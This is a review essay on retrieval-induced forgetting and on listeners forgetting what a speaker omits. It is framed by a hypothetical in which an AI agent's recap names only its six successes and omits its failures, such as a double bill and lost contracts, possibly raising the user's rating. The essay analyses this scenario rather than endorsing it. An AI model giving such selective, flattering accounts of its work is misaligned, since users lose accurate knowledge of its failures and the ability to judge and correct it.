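# Selective reminders and retrieval-induced forgetting in users' recall of outcomes

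## How recalling some events makes related ones harder to recall

Retrieval-induced forgetting occurs when recalling some of what a person has learned makes related things harder to recall afterwards. Anderson, Bjork and Bjork (1994), in *Remembering Can Cause Forgetting*, named the effect and devised the experiment that most later studies have adapted. Psychologists have since found it with word lists, witnessed scenes, descriptions of people and memories from people's own lives. It could matter whenever someone goes back over part of a past they once knew in full, such as when an AI agent, a program that carries out many-step tasks for a user, finishes a job and sends the user a summary of what it did.

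Suppose an agent did ten tasks for a user while moving a small firm's records to a new system. Six went well and four went badly, including billing one customer twice and losing a folder of contracts. The user knew about all ten at the time. The agent then sends a recap that names only the six successes, and some time later the user rates the agent. The user would probably have forgotten some of the tasks anyway. The question is whether the recap makes the four failures harder to recall than if there had been no recap, and whether that raises the rating.

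### The three-phase experiment

Anderson and colleagues split learning, recalling and testing into separate phases. In the study phase, 36 psychology students worked through a booklet in which each page paired a category with one of its members, such as "Fruit Orange". They had five seconds for each pair. The booklet held eight categories of six words each, plus some filler, and mixed the categories so that students had little chance to link one fruit with another.

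The students then practised recalling half of the words from half of the categories. For example, a page showed "Fruit" and the letters "Or", and the student had ten seconds to complete the word from memory. They practised each of these words three times, at increasing intervals. After 20 minutes of unrelated reasoning problems, they took a surprise test. For each category name, they had 30 seconds to write down every member they had seen in the experiment.

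This procedure sorts the words into three kinds. Suppose a student studied orange and banana as fruit, and chair and table as furniture, and then practised only orange. Orange is a practised item. Banana is an unpractised related item because it belongs to the same category as orange. Chair and table are baseline items because the student practised nothing from their category.

| Term | Label in the papers | In the word experiment | In the ten-task case |
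|---|---|---|---|
| Practised items | Rp+ | Orange | The six successes that the recap names |
| Unpractised related items | Rp− | Banana | The four failures that the recap omits |
| Baseline items | Nrp | Chair, table | Tasks from another project that the agent never recapped |

All ten tasks belong to the project that the recap covers, so the baseline has to come from a second project that the agent did for the same user at about the same time and never summarised. The baseline should consist only of that project's failures. People may remember failures better or worse than successes whatever a recap contains, so comparing the failures left out of the recap with a mix of successes and failures would confuse that difference with forgetting. This problem arises because the agent always mentions its successes. Anderson and colleagues avoided it by rotating the words, so that across students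 every word served equally often as a practised, an unpractised related and a baseline item.

An experiment by Macrae and MacLeod on impressions of people, which Kliegl and Bäuml describe in *Retrieval-induced forgetting*, more closely resembles the case of the two projects. Participants saw character traits of two men, John and Bill, and then had to recall half of one man's traits. If that man was John, they later recalled fewer of his remaining traits than of Bill's. John corresponds to the recapped project and Bill to the other one.

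The laboratory studies differ from the recap in two ways. First, the students did the recalling themselves, whereas the user only reads what the agent has written. Kliegl and Bäuml also report forgetting in people who only listened to someone else recall, however. Second, the students practiced recalling soon after learning. Bäuml and Kliegl (2025), in *Retrieval-induced remembering and forgetting*, put the usual gap at five minutes or less and report that much longer gaps tend to reverse the effect.

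### Measuring the loss

The arithmetic is easiest to see in one set of figures from Goodmon and Anderson (2011), in *Semantic integration as a boundary condition on inhibitory processes in episodic retrieval*. Participants recalled 81% of the practised items, 68% of the baseline items and 55% of the unpractised related items. Retrieval-induced forgetting is the difference between the last two numbers:

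68% − 55% = 13 percentage points.

Participants failed to recall 45% of the unpractised related items, but most of this had nothing to do with practice, because they also failed to recall 32% of the baseline items. They had never properly learned some of those words and had since forgotten others. Forgetting over time cannot account for the further 13 points, because participants saw both kinds of item only once, in the study phase, as Rowland, Bates and DeLosh (2014) point out in *On the reliability of retrieval-induced forgetting*. They had as long to forget "banana" as "chair", but they practised another fruit and did not practise any furniture words.

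In the 1994 experiment, the students recalled 73.6% of practised words, 48.4% of baseline words and 37.5% of unpractised related words. The loss of about 11 points from baseline was still present after 20 minutes. Half of the categories contained common members, such as orange for fruit, and half contained uncommon ones, such as hickory for tree. Recall of unpractised common words fell 15.7 points below their baseline, compared with only 6.3 points for uncommon ones. This is a little surprising, since weaker memories might seem more fragile. Researchers disagree about the cause of the forgetting. Some argue that the mind suppresses memories that compete with the one it is looking for, and others that the practised memories interfere with recall of the others at the test.

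Part of the loss arose during the test. Students given only a category name tended to write down the practised words first, which can itself hinder recall of the rest. In a second experiment, with 48 students, Anderson and colleagues controlled the order of recall by giving the first two letters of every word. When common words were tested before the practised ones, so that recalling the practised words could not interfere, students still recalled fewer of the unpractised words than of the matching baseline words (77.8% against 85.4%, a loss of 7.6 percentage points). Uncommon words showed no loss, and the difference was too small to be reliable when both kinds were pooled.

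The figure with the order fixed is cleaner for theories of memory. But the free test is closer to what happens when a user looks back on a project without prompting, because the user has no first-letter cues for the agent's mistakes and is likely to think of the successes from the recap first.

### How large and how reliable the effect is

Murayama, Miyatsu and colleagues (2014), in *Forgetting as a Consequence of Retrieval*, pooled 512 samples from 143 papers. On average, recall of unpractised related items was about a third of a standard deviation below baseline recall (g = 0.35, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.38), which by convention is a small to medium effect. The difference was about 9 percentage points overall, with 11 in studies that left the order of recall free and 5 in studies that controlled it.

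The results behind this average vary a good deal. Some come from studies designed to prevent or reverse the forgetting, so Murayama and colleagues think the average probably understates the typical effect. Publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, would inflate the average instead. They calculate that it would take 56,111 unpublished null results to make the average statistically insignificant. This is good evidence that the effect is not zero, but it doesn't guarantee that 9 points is the right size.

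The amount of forgetting varies with how closely the items are connected. Across four experiments, Goodmon and Anderson found strong forgetting when the practised and unpractised words had few associations in meaning, and none when they had many. Murayama and colleagues compared passages of connected sentences with passages whose connections the experimenters had broken up, and found an effect of 0.01 for the connected versions and 0.25 for the disconnected ones. Tasks within a project are often connected. If the agent lost the contracts and then did well to rebuild the index that listed them, reading about the index may well remind the user of the lost contracts. By the same reasoning, a recap would more easily make the user forget a failure unrelated to the other tasks, such as the double bill. These studies tested words and passages rather than agents' tasks, so applying their results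 here is an extrapolation.

Rowland and colleagues tried to repeat the original experiment with larger samples. They used only common category members, which had shown the most forgetting in 1994, and doubled the number of categories. Their 72 students recalled 45% of baseline items and 41% of unpractised related items (d = 0.31, on a scale much like g). In a second run, with fewer categories and a wait of five minutes instead of 20, 140 people recruited online recalled 50% and 42% (d = 0.38). The effect therefore appeared in both the student and online samples. But in the first run, which was closer to the original, the loss was only 4 points, compared with almost 16 in the original for the same sort of word.

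Their third experiment used a different design, in which some categories overlapped: belt appeared under leather and pajamas under cotton, though both are clothing. This made it possible to test for forgetting across categories as well as make the standard comparison within them. The 67 students showed neither kind of forgetting. Within categories, they recalled 56% of the unpractised related items and 52% of the baseline items, a difference well within chance.

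*Does inhibition cause forgetting after selective retrieval?* (Potter, Huszar and Huber, 2018) re-examined a 2015 brain-imaging study by Wimber and colleagues, in which participants practised recalling certain pictures and then had to pick the picture they had studied from two very similar ones. The original analysis had counted every missed deadline as a wrong answer. Without those trials, the data no longer showed reliably more forgetting for the competing pictures than for the practised ones. Potter and colleagues then ran the behavioural part of the study twice more and found no forgetting. Choosing between two near-identical photographs is very different from recalling what happened, so this result weakens the imaging evidence more than the basic effect. FORRT's *Accelerated relearning after retrieval-induced forgetting*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated studies, records another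 failed replication, from 2015. That study concerned the relearning of forgotten items and bears on the basic effect only indirectly.

The evidence as a whole supports a real but modest effect. *Tracing memory suppression and transformation*, a 2026 review, still treats the forgetting as well documented in word lists, eyewitness memory and autobiographical memory, and describes the dispute as being about its mechanism. In the standard design, it seems fair to expect a loss of 4 to 11 points, so the 13 points in the worked example are on the high side.

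### Strengthening, weakening and hiding

The recap in the ten-task case could leave the user thinking mostly of successes without causing any forgetting, because mentioning the six successes may only strengthen the user's memory of them. In the figures from Goodmon and Anderson, practice raised recall from the baseline of 68% to 81%, a gain of 13 points, while recall of the unpractised related items was 13 points below the baseline. Someone who compared only the practised items with the unpractised related ones would see a gap of 26 points and might attribute all of it to forgetting, when half of it is better memory for the practised items. In the 1994 experiment the same gap was about 36 points, of which 25 were gain and 11 were loss.

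Practice can improve recall of some items without impairing recall of related ones. When Anderson and colleagues fixed the order of the test, students recalled 79.9% of the practised uncommon words and 62.9% of the unpractised related words, against a baseline of 62.7%. So if a company surveyed its users after a recap and found that they remembered the agent's successes far better than its failures, that would not show that the recap had made anyone forget. The company would need to compare these results with recall of the second project, which had no recap.

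A recap can also hide a failure that the user never knew about. If the agent billed a customer twice and the user didn't notice, the user has no memory of the double bill for the recap to weaken. Even with a perfect memory, the user would rate the agent on a mistaken view of what it did. This kind of omission can also reduce recall much more than forgetting does. In the worked figures, forgetting lowers the chance of recalling an item from 68% to 55%, but a user has no chance of recalling an event they never learned of.

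Retrieval-induced forgetting can only weaken memories the user already had, so the case stipulates that the user knew of all ten tasks. A real study could check this with a record of which outcomes each user had opened or responded to at the time. Asking users to list what went well and what went badly before the recap arrives would disturb the memories under study more, because making the list is itself practice at recalling all ten.

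## Competing explanations of the forgetting

The competing explanations differ on whether the forgetting requires a person to recall something. In the ten-task case, a user can read a recap without recalling anything, so the recap might cause no forgetting if recall is required.

### Inhibition, blocking and context

Anderson and colleagues explained their 1994 results by inhibition, a process that suppresses competing memories during recall. The cue "Fruit Or" brings several fruits to mind, including banana, and the mind suppresses banana because it interferes with recalling orange. The suppression outlasts the practice phase and weakens the memory of banana itself, so the student struggles to recall it at the test. This would explain why recall of common words fell more than recall of uncommon ones. A common fruit tends to come to mind when someone is trying to recall another fruit, and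 so needs suppressing, but few people think of hickory when trying to recall another tree.

Under the blocking account, the link between "Fruit" and orange grows stronger each time the student recalls orange, while banana is unaffected. At the test, "Fruit" keeps bringing orange to mind, and the student gives up before reaching banana. Stephan Lewandowsky describes a mathematical version in the Psychonomic Society's *Is iron stronger than copper?* This version, the Search of Associative Memory model, treats recall as a series of searches. An item's chance of coming up in a search depends on its strength relative to everything else linked to the cue. Suppose orange, banana and lemon each have a strength of 1. A search for fruit then finds banana one time in three. If practice raises orange to 4, the total rises to 6 and a search finds banana only one time in six, although banana is as strong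 as before.

In *Putting Retrieval-Induced Forgetting in Context*, Jonker, Seli and MacLeod proposed a third account in 2013. People remember things better when they are mentally back in the situation where they learned them. Jonker and colleagues argue that switching from studying words to recalling them changes a person's mental context, so the experiment creates separate study and practice contexts. At the test, "Furniture" brings back the study context, the only one in which furniture appeared. "Fruit" could bring back either context, but it usually brings back the practice context, which is more recent. Banana never appeared in that context, so the context doesn't help the student recall it. On this account, forgetting requires both a change of context between study and practice and a test that brings the practice context back.

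Inhibition and blocking are compatible explanations of the forgetting. In *A progress report on the inhibitory account of retrieval-induced forgetting*, Storm and Levy (2012) defend inhibition but accept that blocking may contribute to every case. The dispute is over whether inhibition contributes at all.

### New cues and recognition tests

Inhibition and blocking lead to different predictions when researchers change the practice or the test. The averages below come from Murayama and colleagues and use the same scale as their overall figure of 0.35.

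| Change to the experiment | Prediction under inhibition | Prediction under blocking | Average forgetting (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test with a new cue, such as "Yellow" for banana | Forgetting | None | 0.16 |
| Test by recognition | Forgetting | Little or none | 0.32 |
| Practice with cues that fit no word | Forgetting | Much less forgetting | 0.28 |
| Restudy instead of recall | None | Forgetting | 0.07 (not statistically significant) |
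| Recall of the category name instead of the item | None | Forgetting | 0.37 |

If practice only strengthens the link between "Fruit" and orange, a cue unrelated to oranges, such as "Yellow", should bring banana to mind as easily as if the student had never practised orange. But if the mind has suppressed banana itself, the word should be harder to recall from any cue. Anderson and Spellman, who devised this test, had students study blood and tomato under "Red", and radish and cracker under "Food". Practising blood made the students worse at recalling radish, which is also red, although they had both studied radish and been tested on it under "Food".

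Critics reply that a new cue may not be new, because someone who sees "Yellow" might think back to the list of fruits and remember orange that way. Storm and Levy describe an experiment by Camp and colleagues in which new cues revealed forgetting only in people who had noticed the connection between the study list and the test. In *No retrieval-induced forgetting using item-specific independent cues*, Camp, Pecher and Schmidt report no forgetting with such cues in four further experiments. Against the critics, Murayama and colleagues cite a study that told participants to think of the original category. This removed the forgetting, perhaps because participants then had two cues instead of one. If thinking of the category caused the forgetting, the instruction should have preserved it. The average of 0.16 is small but statistically reliable, and I expect few defenders of blocking to find it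 decisive given the failures to replicate.

In recognition tests, participants see the word itself and decide whether it was on the list. They do not have to retrieve banana from the cue "Fruit", so orange should have little chance to interfere. Yet the average forgetting on these tests is about as large as in the literature as a whole. Bäuml and Kliegl also describe an experiment by Veling and van Knippenberg in which participants only had to decide whether strings of letters were real words. They responded more slowly to unpractised related words than to baseline words, as if the words themselves had become less accessible.

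Recognition tests don't fully rule out blocking either. People may recognise a word because they remember seeing it or because it feels familiar, and remembering can involve a search that blocking could disrupt. Storm and Levy report that Verde and Perfect found forgetting when participants took their time, but none when a deadline forced them to rely mostly on familiarity.

### Strengthening and distraction

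Blocking seems to imply that when practice strengthens orange more, people should recall banana less. Across studies, Murayama and colleagues found that larger gains for the practised items went with larger losses for the unpractised related ones when participants could recall words in any order. The relation disappeared when the experimenters controlled the order (slope 0.02, 95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.16).

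Jeroen Raaijmakers showed that a pure blocking model can produce the same result. According to the Psychonomic Society article, he simulated 10,000 experiments with the search model. The simulated participants recalled 54% of unpractised related items and 64% of baseline items, which reproduced the forgetting, but recall of the practised items was almost uncorrelated with recall of the unpractised related ones. Raaijmakers found that recording only whether a person recalled each item, as experiments do, is too coarse a measure to reveal the relation. The missing correlation therefore does little to rule out blocking, though it doesn't support blocking either.

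Blocking has a harder time explaining forgetting after practice that cannot succeed. Participants see a cue such as "Fruit Wo", which matches no fruit. They recall nothing and so have little opportunity to strengthen any competing item, yet they later forget roughly as much as people whose practice succeeded. Inhibition can explain this because the search itself brings the other fruits to mind. The context account can also explain it, since a failed search may change a person's mental context as much as a successful one.

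The effect of distraction also counts against a pure blocking account. Bäuml and Kliegl describe a 2009 study by Román and colleagues in which participants did a second task while they practised. They still recalled the practised items better afterwards, but they no longer forgot the unpractised related ones. If suppression takes attention, a second task should disrupt it. The second task should not have stopped blocking, because the practised items had still grown stronger. A defender of blocking could reply that items with similar recall scores can differ in strength, an argument that has already been important in the dispute over restudy.

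### Whether only recall causes forgetting

Retrieval specificity is the claim that the forgetting comes from recalling some items, not from strengthening them in other ways. Researchers usually test it by replacing retrieval practice with restudy. Participants see "Fruit Orange" again in full, so they don't need to search for orange or suppress banana. In the 17 samples that Murayama and colleagues pooled, restudy caused no reliable forgetting, even though it can improve memory for the restudied items as much as recall does.

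In another version, participants see "Fr Orange" and recall the category. This should strengthen the link between fruit and orange without making other fruits compete, since participants are already shown the word "orange". Anderson and colleagues found no forgetting of the other fruits with this method in 2000.

Raaijmakers and Jakab (2012), in *Retrieval-induced forgetting without competition*, suspected that the category-naming task had been too easy to strengthen the link between category and item much. To make it harder, they grouped words by properties such as "round" and "cold", chose uncommon examples and removed the first letters of the category name. They also showed the correct answer after every attempt. Their 36 students named the category correctly 98.5% of the time. At the test, the students recalled 64% of practised items, 44% of baseline items and 38% of unpractised related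 items. This 6-point loss occurred even though the students had not had to search for one item among competing items during practice. The loss was 10 points for words tested early in their category and 2 points for those tested late, so earlier answers at the test cannot explain it.

Raaijmakers and Jakab also suggest why earlier studies found no forgetting after gentler substitutes for recall. Without feedback, a participant who recalls orange on the first attempt will probably recall it on the next two, and one who fails will probably keep failing. Recall practice therefore makes some items very strong and leaves others weak. An item can't score higher than "recalled", but its extra strength can still block other items. Recall and its substitutes might therefore produce equal scores for practised items but different amounts of blocking.

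Results vary widely across the seven samples that used category recall. They average 0.37, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.71. Murayama and colleagues note that a hard category task might itself create competition. If so, the forgetting in Raaijmakers and Jakab's experiment could still involve inhibition.

### Combining inhibition and blocking

The type of test may explain some of the disagreement. Grundgeiger (2013), in *Noncompetitive retrieval practice causes retrieval-induced forgetting in cued recall*, found that recalling category names caused forgetting when participants had to recall the words, but not when they only had to recognise them. Rupprecht and Bäuml (2016), in *Retrieval-induced forgetting in item recognition*, then ran three recognition and three recall experiments comparing ordinary recall practice with recalling the category, rating how pleasant a word was and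 picturing the object it named.

All these forms of practice caused forgetting in the recall experiments, but only ordinary recall practice did so in the recognition experiments. In the first recognition experiment, 59 students rated how sure they were that they had seen each word. Rupprecht and Bäuml counted only "definitely old" answers and subtracted false alarms. By this measure, the students recognised 63% of baseline words, 55% of words related to those they had practised recalling, and 62% of words related to those whose category they had recalled. The loss faded when less confident answers were counted too, but in a model that used the full range of ratings, memory was again weaker only after ordinary recall practice.

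Rupprecht and Bäuml proposed a two-factor account to fit these results. Inhibition acts during recall practice and weakens the unpractised memory itself, so the loss can appear in both recall and recognition. Blocking acts at the test and matters mostly when the cue is vague, such as a category name. Ordinary recall practice can cause both. Demanding re-exposure, such as rating or picturing the words, strengthens their links to the category and causes only blocking. Simple restudy may not strengthen those links enough to cause either.

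This account explains the recognition results well, but it explains the experiments by Jonker and colleagues less well. They first confirmed that simple restudy caused no forgetting in 30 students. They then asked another group to spend a minute between study and restudy imagining their parents' house and sketching its layout, a task meant to change their mental context. This time restudy did cause forgetting. In a repeat of the experiment, students recalled 54% of unpractised related items and 63% of baseline items. When other students answered questions that brought the original study session back to mind just before the test, the forgetting disappeared (56% against 57% in the repeat). It isn't obvious why sketching a house should strengthen blocking, and inhibition should not occur during restudy.

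In a larger experiment with 164 participants, Jonker and colleagues used ordinary recall practice and paired each category with one short video during study and another during practice. Participants who saw the practice video again at the test showed clear forgetting (d = 0.72), while those who saw the study video showed no reliable forgetting. If practice had lastingly suppressed the memory itself, both groups should have shown forgetting.

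Context alone does not easily explain the forgetting found in experiments where participants practise by producing category members that were not on the study list. These participants usually know that the test covers only the original list, so they have good reason to think back to the study phase, though they may not fully control which context comes to mind. Murayama and colleagues still found an average effect of 0.29 in these experiments.

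### How far the meta-analysis settles the dispute

Murayama and colleagues concluded that their comparisons largely supported inhibition, though some results challenged it. They cite the results for recognition, new cues and restudy, as well as the difference between common and uncommon words. In studies that controlled the order of recall, the average effect was 0.49 for words strongly linked to their category and zero for weakly linked ones. Inhibition predicts this difference, but the figures come from only four samples. Storm and Levy report that other researchers did not find the difference, though their experiments did not control the order of recall.

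The evidence from different groups of people is mixed. If suppression depends on mental control, groups with weaker control should forget less. But older adults showed nearly as much forgetting as younger adults (0.42 against 0.47), and children also showed a substantial effect. Storm and Levy argue that poor control can also cause forgetting, because people who cannot suppress the practised items at the test will suffer more blocking. They cite a study of people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, who showed normal forgetting when given category names but none when given a letter cue for each word. This result fits the two-factor account, but that account makes inhibition harder to disprove, since both more and less forgetting can count as evidence for it.

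These comparisons are also correlational. Studies that used recognition tests may have differed from those that used recall tests in materials, timing or instructions, and the averages cannot separate these influences from the effect of test type. Storm co-wrote both the meta-analysis and the review defending inhibition, so they are not independent assessments.

Murayama and colleagues found an average effect of 0.33 in studies whose participants learned the groupings during the experiment, close to the overall average. This suggests that the forgetting doesn't depend on items people have grouped together all their lives, such as fruit. It could therefore also occur with recaps, where billing a customer and losing a folder are linked only because both happened in the same project.

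### What each account predicts for a recap

According to the inhibition account, reminders cause forgetting only if the user actively tries to recall the successes. Just reading that the agent rebuilt the index should not suppress the memory of the double bill. Suppression could occur if the user tried to remember how the agent had rebuilt the index and the double bill came to mind instead. The experiments with impossible cues suggest that the attempt need not succeed. A user who was busy with something else while reading would probably suppress the memory less.

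If blocking explains the forgetting, a recap could cause it without making the user recall anything, as long as it strengthened the link between the project and its successes enough that they later came to mind instead of the failures. The weak results for restudy suggest that a quick look at a plain list would often not be enough, while a recap that made the user judge or picture each success might have a stronger effect. Under blocking, naming the failure should bring it back to mind. A user who could not think of any mistakes when asked about the project might answer at once if asked, "Did the agent bill a customer twice?"

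Under the context account, reading the recap could be enough to cause forgetting if it arrived in a different setting from the work. When asked about the project, the user would think back to the recap, which didn't mention the double bill. Reopening the messages from the day of the mistake should help the user remember it, because it would return them to the original context.

The two-factor account implies that reading alone could cause blocking, while active recall could add inhibition. A study could separate these effects by asking some users to list the agent's failures and asking others whether particular failures had occurred. If the recap reduced the number of failures users listed but not the number they recognised, blocking would be the more likely cause. A reduction in both would suggest inhibition.

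## How a speaker's omissions affect a listener's memory

A user who reads a recap is more like someone listening to another person's memories than like the students who completed "Fruit Or" for themselves. Cuc, Koppel and Hirst began the research on listeners with *Silence Is Not Golden* (2007). They found that listeners are more likely to forget something a speaker leaves out when the speaker recalls related things than when the speaker avoids the subject altogether. They called this effect socially shared retrieval-induced forgetting.

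### Word pairs, stories and conversation

Cuc and colleagues adapted the three-phase experiment for pairs of people. Both people studied the same material, then one practised recalling part of it aloud while the other listened. The speaker's choices determined which items were practised, related but unpractised, or baseline for both people. Both later took a memory test.

Their first experiment used word pairs and their second used stories. *Forgetting the Unforgettable Through Conversation* (Coman, Manier and Hirst, 2009) explains how a story can take the place of a word list. Each story contained several episodes, and each episode contained several events. A trip to Coney Island, for example, included eating hot dogs and riding the roller coaster. If a speaker recalled only the hot dogs, the roller coaster became an unpractised related item. Events from an episode the speaker never mentioned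 served as the baseline.

In the third experiment, pairs recalled a story together in ordinary conversation, without being told what to mention. The researchers afterwards identified which events each person had mentioned, so the same person could be the speaker for one event and the listener for another. Both speakers and listeners showed retrieval-induced forgetting in all three experiments.

The memory losses were much larger in conversation than when the experimenters chose what the speaker recalled. Coman and colleagues suggest that the quick pace of conversation leaves people little time to search their memories. A long, broad search can bring related events back to mind and protect them from being forgotten.

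The larger losses may also come partly from how people choose what to talk about. A pair might mention the hot dogs but not the roller coaster because neither of them remembered the roller coaster well. The unpractised related items would then be the weaker events of each episode, while the baseline would include the strong and weak events of whole episodes, so recall of the unpractised related items would be lower even if the conversation had caused no forgetting. Pairs may also have skipped some episodes because they remembered them badly, which would bias the comparison the other way. Experiments that assign the speaker's material avoid both problems, so they better estimate how much forgetting a selective account causes.

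In a conference poster, *Retrieval-Induced Forgetting in Social Contexts*, Hung, Ng and Huang (2018) also reported large effects in studies of free conversation. Their meta-analysis found less forgetting where the practised items had gained more from practice, whereas simple blocking would predict more forgetting there. No full version seems to have followed, so there is still no pooled estimate for listeners as solid as the one Murayama and colleagues produced for retrieval-induced forgetting in general.

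### Recalling silently with the speaker

Cuc and colleagues proposed that listeners forget what a speaker leaves out because they silently recall the events along with the speaker, a process they called covert retrieval. When the speaker mentions the hot dogs but not the roller coaster, the listener searches for their own memory of the hot dogs. Whatever makes the speaker forget the roller coaster then acts on the listener too. The proposal doesn't depend on any one theory of forgetting, because silent recall could suppress the memory of the roller coaster, strengthen the memory of the hot dogs or change the listener's mental context.

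The main evidence comes from changing the listener's instructions. Coman and colleagues recount that listeners showed the forgetting when asked to monitor the accuracy of the speaker's memories, but not when asked to monitor how fluently the speaker recalled them, so hearing a selective account was not enough to cause it. To judge accuracy, listeners have to compare what they hear with what they remember, whereas they can judge fluency from pauses and hesitations without thinking about the original events.

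This is still indirect evidence of silent recall. Drost-Lopez and Coman (2018) point out in *Forgetting in Social Chains* that listeners who judge a speaker's accuracy also process what the speaker says more deeply. Judging accuracy might therefore cause blocking without any silent recall, as rating and picturing words seemed to do in Rupprecht and Bäuml's experiments.

In the ten-task case, a user who checks each line of the recap against memory is doing something close to the accuracy task. The fluency result suggests that the recap would cause little or no forgetting in a user who only skims it to see whether the agent needs a reply.

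### When the listener has different memories

The listeners in these experiments had studied the same words or stories as the speakers. An agent and its user would rarely have exactly the same information about a past task. For example, the agent might report that it imported the invoices, while the user remembers waiting for the import to finish before a call with a client.

Coman and colleagues looked for a comparable difference in memories of the September 11 attacks. In their first experiment, 20 people who had lived in the New York City area at the time answered a questionnaire about their own day. The researchers grouped the answers into categories such as time and location. The time category might include when a person woke up and when they first heard about the attacks. An interviewer then asked about some of the answers in half of the main categories. Afterwards, participants saw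 statements about their day and decided as quickly as possible whether each matched their memory.

After a short, selective interview, people took longer to confirm related answers they had not practised in the interview than baseline answers (d = 0.56), even though they had gone over the memories many times before. They also tended to wrongly reject more of the unpractised answers, but this difference was not statistically reliable.

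The second experiment tested listeners. Twenty-two people completed the questionnaire and came back the next day to tell a stranger about their experiences. The conversations lasted seven minutes on average. In 82% of them, the experimenter had to prompt the pair to cover more of the day, for instance by asking them to talk about the early morning.

A speaker's selective account can affect a listener's memories of things the speaker never experienced. Suppose a woman mentioned that she woke at nine, but neither she nor her partner mentioned when they had heard about the attacks. If the partner silently recalled his own morning as she spoke, he would think of when he woke up and not of when he heard the news. He should then be slower to confirm when he heard the news than to confirm a memory from a category that neither of them had discussed. Listeners did show this delay (d = 0.52), and it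 was about as large as the speakers' (d = 0.56).

Neither speakers nor listeners made reliably more errors, however. Coman and colleagues measured speed because they doubted that one conversation could make people forget such well-rehearsed memories, and they describe the result as a loss of accessibility. The sample was small, and because the pairs chose what to talk about, the bias in free conversation could have affected these results too. The questionnaire reduces that problem, since everyone had been able to give each answer the day before, but some answers may still have come to mind more easily than others.

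Slower access could matter when nobody asks about a particular event. Coman and colleagues cite research by the anthropologist Jennifer Cole in Madagascar, where people seemed to have forgotten the brutality of French colonial rule. Cole found that they still remembered it but did not think of it spontaneously. Similarly, a user could confirm at once that the agent billed a customer twice but not think of it when looking back on the project. Stone, Barnier and colleagues later studied forgetting in personal memories that people discussed in pairs (*Forgetting Our Personal Past*, 2012).

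### How much listeners forget and why

Chu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Item Strength on Retrieval-Induced Forgetting in Social Interaction*, directly compared speakers and listeners. They put 56 students into 28 same-sex pairs of strangers. Both students in each pair studied six words from each of eight categories. Half the categories contained common members, which come to mind quickly, and half contained uncommon ones. The speaker then practised half the words from four of the categories, three times each, reading every completed category-word pair aloud. The listener rated how correct each answer was on a seven-point scale. After three minutes of arithmetic, both students had 90 seconds per category to recall the words on their own.

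In a second experiment, another 28 pairs went through the study list twice before practice. The table shows the percentage of common words the students recalled, followed by the losses in percentage points for common and uncommon words.

| Experiment and role | Practised items | Baseline items | Unpractised related items | Loss for common words | Loss for uncommon words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
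| Studied once, speakers | 86.3 | 46.4 | 35.1 | 11.3 | 4.2 |
| Studied once, listeners | 82.1 | 47.6 | 35.1 | 12.5 | 2.4 |
| Studied twice, speakers | 79.2 | 57.4 | 44.6 | 12.8 | −0.6 |
| Studied twice, listeners | 84.7 | 62.4 | 50.5 | 11.9 | 0.4 |

Listeners forgot about as much as speakers. All four losses for common words were statistically reliable, but none of the losses for uncommon words were. Listeners also recalled the practised items much better. Among those who studied the list once, hearing a common word raised recall by almost 35 points, nearly three times the loss for the words the speaker left out. If a recap worked the same way, most of the gap between recall of successes and recall of failures would come from better memory for the successes.

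Only the speaker could see the screen. The listeners had no written cue and probably heard the category and the word together, so they would have had little time to recall the word themselves. Their forgetting may therefore have come less from searching memory than from checking whether the speaker's answer sounded right. This would make the experiment more relevant to a recap, which also gives the user the answers.

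Chu and colleagues attribute the forgetting in both speakers and listeners to inhibition, because they expect blocking to affect common and uncommon words alike. The evidence is stronger for listeners, because speakers who studied the list once did not reliably differ in how much they forgot of each kind of word. Studying the list twice improved recall but did not increase forgetting, which fits poorly with the idea that stronger memories are suppressed more. Chu and colleagues suggest that repeated study may make a word easier to remember without making it a stronger competitor.

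Four earlier experiments by Abel and Bäuml suggest that speakers and listeners can differ in how much they forget. In these experiments too, a speaker practised while a listener judged the answers, but the final test varied. According to *Investigating the Cognitive Neural Mechanisms of Socially Shared Retrieval-Induced Forgetting* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026), participants saw only category names in the first experiment and category names with initial letters in the second. The other two used recognition tests, in which participants saw whole words and decided whether they had studied them. Speakers and listeners showed forgetting on every kind of test. Chu and colleagues report that listeners showed as much forgetting as speakers when the test gave only category names, but less on the recognition tests.

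Abel and Bäuml interpreted these results with the two-factor account, which attributes a loss in recognition mainly to inhibition. The smaller loss in listeners then suggests that inhibition affects them, but less than it affects speakers. They proposed that listeners experience more blocking than speakers, which would explain why the totals matched when people had only category names.

Inhibition may be weaker in listeners for two reasons. Rating each answer is a second task, and a second task during practice removed the forgetting in the experiment by Román and colleagues. A listener can also wait for the speaker's answer and decide whether it seems familiar, which gives banana little chance to compete.

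Chu and colleagues doubt this interpretation, because blocking should have made their listeners forget uncommon words too. But their tests gave only category names as cues, which allows both blocking and inhibition to act, so the tests are poorly suited to measuring how much inhibition contributes. Chen and colleagues, whose participants watched a partner's answers appear on a screen, prefer inhibition as the explanation but accept that neither recall scores nor recordings of brain activity can rule out blocking. The recognition results are still the best evidence on how listeners differ from speakers, and they support Abel and Bäuml's view that both processes occur in listeners, with less inhibition than in speakers.

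### Expertise, trust and group membership

If the forgetting depends on silent recall, listeners with more reason to recall along with the speaker should forget more. Koppel, Wohl and colleagues tested this in *The effect of listening to others remember on subsequent memory* (2014). They measured both the forgetting and social contagion, in which listeners adopt a speaker's mistakes as their own memories. Speakers whom listeners regarded as experts caused less forgetting but more contagion than non-experts. In another experiment, neutral speakers differed from untrustworthy ones in the same way.

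Covert retrieval can explain both halves of this pattern. People who doubt a speaker check the account against their own memories, which makes them less likely to accept the speaker's errors but more likely to forget what the speaker omits. People who trust an expert check less and are more likely to accept mistakes.

The experiment on trust compared neutral speakers with untrustworthy ones, so it shows that distrust increases the forgetting, but not that strong trust would reduce it below the level for a neutral speaker. The results for expertise make such a reduction more likely, though people can regard someone as an expert without trusting them.

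*Who Will Influence Memories of Listeners* (Mao, An and colleagues, 2021), which took account of listeners' attitudes to euthanasia, also found that forgetting was more likely with non-expert speakers than with experts. When the topic was relevant to the listeners, however, forgetting could also occur with an expert who shared their attitude. A speaker's expertise alone therefore does not prevent forgetting in listeners who have another reason to follow the speaker closely.

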